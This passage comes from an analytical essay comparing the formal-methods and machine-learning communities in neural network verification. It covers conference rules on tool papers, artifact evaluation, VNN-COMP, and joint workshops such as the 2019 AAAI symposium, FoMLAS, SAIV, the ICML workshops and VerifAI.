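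Two years later, the team has rewritten the program to run twice as fast, support more kinds of layer and have far better documentation, but it contains no new algorithm. Under CAV's rules, the team can submit this as a tool paper. At NeurIPS, the team could argue that the speed-up counts as originality, since improved efficiency is one form of originality under the 2026 guidelines. It would be harder to present the documentation and the extra layers as a contribution.

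Now suppose another team develops a training method that raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by two points. NeurIPS reviewers have reason to reward this, because one of their questions is whether the work handles a difficult task better than earlier work did. The team could also submit to CAV, which lists formal methods for machine learning among its topics, but it would have to write a regular paper and convince reviewers of its technical depth, and a higher score on a standard data set is not one of CAV's criteria.

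### Do the rules make results more reliable?

The rules define what authors must submit, but they are not evidence that the software gets better, and that effect is difficult to measure. When evaluation is voluntary, authors with good software are more likely to take part, so their artifacts would look better even if evaluation had no effect. Compulsory evaluation leaves no unevaluated tool papers for comparison.

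CAV's changes may provide a way around this. A researcher could install the tools from the 2025, 2026 and 2027 tool papers a few years later and count how many still run and reproduce the published results. If the 2026 tools did much worse, the requirement probably helped. The comparison would be imperfect because the page limits and other criteria for tool papers also changed.

Neural network verification alone would supply too few papers to measure this effect. Of the 56 accepted papers listed in ETAPS's *TACAS 2026*, only one has a title that is clearly about verifying neural networks, and it concerns the robustness of graph neural networks. TACAS covers the analysis of all kinds of systems, of which neural networks are a small part. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, since one of the two programme chairs was Guy Katz, the lead author of *Reluplex*. Any measured effect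 would have to come from software research in general, where experiments may need less special hardware.

Tobler and colleagues could examine GloRo's code because it was public, and VNN-COMP exposes wrong answers because its tools all run on the same problems. An artifact committee usually runs one tool at a time, on problems the tool's authors chose. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that public code and shared problems may do more for soundness than an artifact badge does.

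### Testing the incentive argument

People often explain the divide by saying that each community produces the work its conferences reward. On this view, formal-methods researchers earn credit for maintained tools and correct answers, while machine-learning researchers earn it for higher scores on standard data sets and for new training methods.

Under their written rules, CAV and TACAS publish tool papers, require working software for them, and can accept a paper about a new version of an existing tool. ETAPS gives an award for tool maintenance. The NeurIPS main track has no equivalent of any of these.

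However, the rules are less one-sided than the argument implies. NeurIPS tells reviewers that evaluating existing methods can be as valuable as inventing a new one, and that use-inspired papers should be welcome to use unusual data sets that fit a real need, which would suit a study of aircraft networks. Most of CAV's criteria for regular papers, such as novelty and significance, would be familiar to a machine-learning reviewer.

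α,β-CROWN is the main counterexample. Despite its roots in machine-learning research, its code is public and its developers maintain it. In 2025, the team consisted of a student leader, a faculty adviser and six other members at the University of Illinois. It published a frozen version of the code for reproducing its competition results and a separate main version for everyone else, which is close to what an artifact committee would ask for.

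The team's papers also help explain how this is possible. In 2025, for example, the developers added a method called Clip-and-Verify to the program and had a paper about it under review. The rewards for new methods can therefore sustain a tool's development as long as each improvement is also publishable, but they give less support to bug fixes and documentation, which produce no papers.

PyRAT is a counterexample from the formal-methods side because its code is closed. The artifact rules allow this. The Functional badge requires a licence that lets the committee run the program, and even the Available badge does not require open source code. Formal-methods conferences reward software that runs, even if not everyone can inspect its code.

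VNN-COMP also affects incentives. A tool keeps its place only if it handles each year's new benchmarks, and participants must supply scripts that install it automatically. According to the competition's announcement, they can also publish a short peer-reviewed paper about their entry. Both communities can earn this reward, which could explain why α,β-CROWN and PyRAT are both maintained despite their different backgrounds.

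Two tools are too few to test the incentive argument, and both rank near the top of a competition, where developers don't enter tools they abandoned after one paper. A better test would list every verifier published in both communities' venues over several years, and check which ones still install and when their developers last updated them. If tools from CAV and TACAS lasted much longer than tools from NeurIPS and ICML, that would be good evidence for the incentive argument.

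Urban's complaint that machine-learning researchers undervalue formal-methods work is an opinion about how people behave, so the written rules can neither confirm nor refute it. NeurIPS's criteria allow verification papers, and many have appeared there. Reviewers could still apply the criteria in a way that disadvantages them, for instance by treating an exact result on a small network as less significant than an approximate one on a large network. Checking this would require comparing review scores and acceptance rates for verification papers with those for other papers on robustness.

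## Have joint workshops brought the two communities together?

Joint meetings began almost as early as the field itself. In August 2017, a month after *Reluplex* appeared at CAV, researchers from both communities met for a week at Dagstuhl, a conference centre in Germany, for a seminar called *Machine Learning and Formal Methods*. Several workshop series followed, and the longest-running, now called SAIV, takes place alongside CAV. A similar workshop ran at ICML in 2022 and 2023, but the machine-learning conferences have since turned to other kinds of verification.

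### The 2019 symposium at Stanford

In March 2019, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) hosted a three-day symposium at Stanford University on verifying neural networks. Its chairs were Clark Barrett of Stanford, a co-author of *Reluplex*, and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London. According to *Reports of the AAAI 2019 Spring Symposium Series* (Baldini, Barrett and colleagues, 2019), the chairs wanted to bring together communities that were publishing separately on network verification, including formal verification, security and AI.

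The review rules suited this aim. AAAI invited both new papers, which reviewers judged by conference standards, and published ones, which got only a light review. Someone with a paper at CAV or NeurIPS could therefore present it again to people who had missed it.

AAAI's *Verification of Neural Networks (VNN19)* programme has two invited talks and 18 contributed ones. The invited talks were on subjects close to machine learning. Suman Jana of Columbia University spoke on training networks that are easy to verify, and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham of DeepMind on making verification tighter and faster. The contributed talks leaned towards formal methods. Several concerned aircraft or other control systems, Guy Katz's group presented Marabou, and only one title was clearly about training a robust network.

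The last session was about benchmarks. Armando Tacchella, who had verified the robot-arm network in 2010, agreed with Barrett to lead an effort to collect them in a standard format. VNN-LIB later served this purpose, and the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) traces its origin to the symposium on its website. This symposium is the clearest case of a joint meeting changing how people work afterwards.

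The event started under an AI association, but its follow-up, VNN20, moved to CAV, a formal-methods conference, in 2020. The first competition was held that year, and it has stayed at CAV since.

### From FoMLAS to SAIV

CAV already had a workshop on a related subject, Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems (FoMLAS). In *CFP*, Katz (2019) announced its second edition, which he chaired with Nina Narodytska of VMware Research in New York that July. Authors could submit new papers, work published elsewhere, or extended abstracts about unfinished work. The committee reviewed all three kinds and put the accepted papers online as informal proceedings.

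The organisers wanted to discuss how formal methods could make systems with machine-learned parts more predictable and explainable. Albarghouthi, Katz and Narodytska gave the same goal for 2021 in *4th Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems (FoMLAS)*. This call to apply formal methods to machine learning would naturally attract people who already worked on formal methods.

A second workshop, WOLVERINE (Workshop on Open Problems in Learning and Verification of Neural Networks), made more effort to mix its audience. It ran in 2021 and 2022, the second time as part of the Federated Logic Conference (FLoC), a large joint meeting of logic and verification conferences. It welcomed researchers from formal methods, machine learning and the area between them. After a keynote and three short talks, each of the three speakers hosted a discussion table.

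FoMLAS and WOLVERINE merged into the International Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV), which first met in Montreal in July 2024. SAIV called that meeting its seventh because it counted the six editions of FoMLAS but not those of WOLVERINE. The proceedings started again from one, so dblp lists the same meeting as the *1st International Symposium on AI Verification 2024* (2024). The 2026 symposium is therefore the ninth by SAIV's count and the third by the numbering of the proceedings.

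| Year | Meeting | Organisers' count | Proceedings | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | FoMLAS | 6th | | 7 |
| 2024 | SAIV, Montreal | 7th | First | 9 |
| 2025 | SAIV, Zagreb | 8th | Second | 13, plus 4 on the competition |
| 2026 | SAIV, Lisbon | 9th | Third | 17, plus 4 on the competition |

In *Preface*, Giacobbe and Lukina (2026) introduce the 2025 meeting as the eighth, although it is the "Second" in the volume's title.

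They also report that SAIV received 28 submissions that year. Three committee members reviewed each one, knowing who had written it. The committee accepted eight regular papers, four extended abstracts and a case study. Attendees also presented more than 20 posters, some on unpublished work.

A bookseller's description of the 2026 proceedings, *AI Verification*, gives 34 submissions, 17 full papers and four competition papers. SAIV is growing but remains small, as TACAS accepted more than three times as many papers that year.

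### The workshops at ICML

The Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning brought formal verification to a machine-learning conference. The first edition was held in Baltimore on 22 July 2022, according to Fraunhofer's entry *Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning 2022*.

Its programme, published by ICML, includes 23 contributed papers. Alessandro De Palma presented a certified training method based on interval bounds. Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein had a poster on their repair of randomized smoothing, and another poster was on finding better noise distributions for smoothing. From the verification side, Stanley Bak, who built nnenum, co-authored a paper with Hoang-Dung Tran on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Lomuscio had a paper on networks designed to be easier to verify, and Barrett co-authored one on certifying networks against realistic changes in their input data.

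None of the nine papers at SAIV in 2024 has a title about certified training or randomized smoothing. Two concern robustness, and others cover subjects such as control systems, program verification and code generation. The ICML workshop therefore brought the two communities' methods closer together than SAIV did, at least in these two years.

ICML's *2nd Workshop on Formal Verification of Machine Learning*, held in 2023, had eight invited speakers and ten organisers from several institutions. According to its abstract, the organisers wanted to raise awareness of formal verification and bring together researchers from different backgrounds.

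The organisers then proposed a third edition of the workshop (WFVML) for NeurIPS in December 2024, with a broader scope that covered both the verification of machine-learning systems and the use of machine learning to verify ordinary software. They explained that researchers in the two areas had interacted little because they wrote for different audiences and preferred different conferences. The website presents the event only as a proposal, so it may never have taken place.

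This explanation resembles Urban's complaint from the same year, but it comes from people who had run workshops at a machine-learning conference. It also suggests that two editions at ICML had not been enough to bring the two communities together.

### What VerifAI covers

In April 2025, another machine-learning conference, ICLR, hosted VerifAI, a workshop with a similar aim and a different subject. The organisers, Lee, Zhao and colleagues, in *VerifAI*, wanted to connect generative AI, such as large language models, with tools that check correctness, such as theorem provers. Its call for papers asked for work on several subjects:

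- language models that help write proofs or guide a search for one
- formal tools that check or constrain what a language model produces
- AI systems that act as verifiers and give "soft assurances" instead of proofs
- data sets and benchmarks for reasoning, theorem proving and code generation

The special theme for 2025 was code written by language models.

The VerifAI workshop barely covers certified robustness. Most of it concerns a single output, such as a program or a proof, which a separate tool can check, whereas a robustness proof covers a whole region of inputs. A program can pass its check even if a slightly different prompt would have made the model write a wrong one.

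VerifAI's review was double-blind. Accepted papers appear on the website but do not count as formal publications, so authors can still submit the same work to a conference. This matters to machine-learning researchers because their main conferences generally refuse papers that have already appeared in proceedings.

Lee, Shah and colleagues organised a second VerifAI workshop, VerifAI-2, at ICLR in April 2026. Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT, who had been on the FoMLAS committee in 2019, joined the organisers and gave the keynote at SAIV three months after the workshop. Gagandeep Singh, the first author of the DeepPoly paper, co-authored three papers at VerifAI-2. VerifAI lists SAIV and the ICML workshop series as related venues. The two communities still have some people in common, even though the subject has moved away from robustness.

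### Who takes part?

Programmes list the speakers, authors and committee members but not the audience, so they only partly show who meets whom. They do show that the same four people had a role in each of the four meetings below.

| | AAAI 2019 | FoMLAS 2019 | ICML workshop 2022 | SAIV 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark Barrett | chair | committee | author | committee |
| Suman Jana | invited speaker | committee | invited speaker | committee |
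| Taylor Johnson | author | committee | author | chair |
| Alessio Lomuscio | chair | committee | author | committee |

Eight people chaired the 2019 symposium or sat on its committee. Seven of them also chaired FoMLAS or sat on its committee that summer, and five of the eight were on SAIV's committee in 2024.

Nine of the 37 members of SAIV's 2024 committee had spoken at the ICML workshop or written a paper for it, so a good share of the people who choose SAIV's papers also take part in meetings at machine-learning conferences. But if the same few people attend all the meetings, the meetings may mostly connect researchers who already know both fields. Committee members also co-wrote four of the nine papers at SAIV that year, which is common at small meetings but doesn't suggest that many newcomers took part.

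SAIV's 2024 committee included people who publish at machine-learning conferences, such as Singh, Jana and Kaidi Xu, a co-author of β-CROWN. Most of the others are better known for formal methods, among them Thomas Henzinger, Guy Katz and Armando Tacchella. The seven chairs that year also came mainly from formal methods.

SAIV's invited speakers are somewhat more varied. In 2025, they included Nora Ammann of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British research funder, and Eleonora Giunchiglia of Imperial College London, who works on combining learning with logical rules. For 2026, SAIV's *2nd CfP* (2026) announced Sara Magliacane of the University of Amsterdam, who studies causality in machine learning, and Lenka Tětková of the Technical University of Denmark, whose talk was about interpreting and steering networks' internal representations. SAIV does invite machine-learning researchers,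 but these speakers do not specialize in certified training or smoothing.

Machine-learning researchers have also taken part in formal-methods events. In 2021, four of the researchers behind β-CROWN, including Jana, Xu and Huan Zhang, organised a workshop on secure and reliable machine learning at ATVA, a verification conference. The speakers included Matthias Hein, Nicholas Carlini, who works on attacks, and Aditi Raghunathan, who developed one of the first certified defences. The workshop shows that leading machine-learning researchers will speak at a formal-methods conference when people they know invite them.

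### SAIV's place beside CAV

SAIV's *CfP—The 8th International Symposium on AI Verification* (2025) states the aim of bringing together researchers from formal methods and artificial intelligence. The 2026 call repeats this aim and adds that papers from these areas are scattered across many conferences, and that attending SAIV should give a broad view of them. SAIV therefore accepts presentations of papers that will not appear in its proceedings, so a researcher can present a NeurIPS paper on certified training there without publishing anything new.

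SAIV's other arrangements favour its neighbours. In 2026, it took place in Lisbon as part of FLoC and added a separate track for papers based on a submission to one of four FLoC conferences:

- CAV
- IJCAR, on automated reasoning
- SAT, on solvers for logical formulas
- KR, on knowledge representation, a branch of AI that relies mostly on logic

Authors in this track could submit until 1 May, five weeks after the ordinary deadline of 26 March. Those with a paper under review at ICML had to meet the March deadline.

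The track omits ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, which is easy to explain, since it exists to draw people from the conferences in the same city and none of the three is part of FLoC. The omission is weak evidence of a preference against machine learning. But the track makes SAIV easier to reach for people already coming to Lisbon, most of whom work on logic and verification.

The call for *P-AI-FM-26*, a workshop at AAAI in January 2026, welcomed published papers from both formal methods conferences (CAV and TACAS) and machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). AAAI also had a "bridge" programme on testing and verifying robots and vehicles, which *Making Embodied AI Reliable with Testing and Formal Verification* (Ruchkin, 2025) described as a way to unite several communities, including machine learning.

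VNN-COMP's organisers also went to that conference, in Singapore, to recruit participants. Their half-day session on 21 January began with talks on why verification matters, the competition's history, and the VNN-LIB and ONNX file formats. After a break, attendees could follow demonstrations in browser-based notebooks of how to run a verifier, turn a network and a property into a benchmark, and enter a tool in the competition.

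The AAAI tutorial took the competition to people who might never attend CAV. However, most work on certified training appears at other venues, and a tutorial teaches people to enter the competition without giving them much say in its format. The tutorial's effect is hard to measure. The number of teams rose from eight to eleven between 2025 and 2026, but two of the new tools, Vibecheck and SuperSimple, came from the competition's own organisers.

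SAIV hosts VNN-COMP, but Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, told teams that they would take part remotely and did not need to attend the conference. A machine-learning group can therefore win the competition without meeting anyone at SAIV. Since 2025, SAIV's proceedings have included competition papers, which give such teams a reason to do more than submit code, but only four appeared in each of the first two years.
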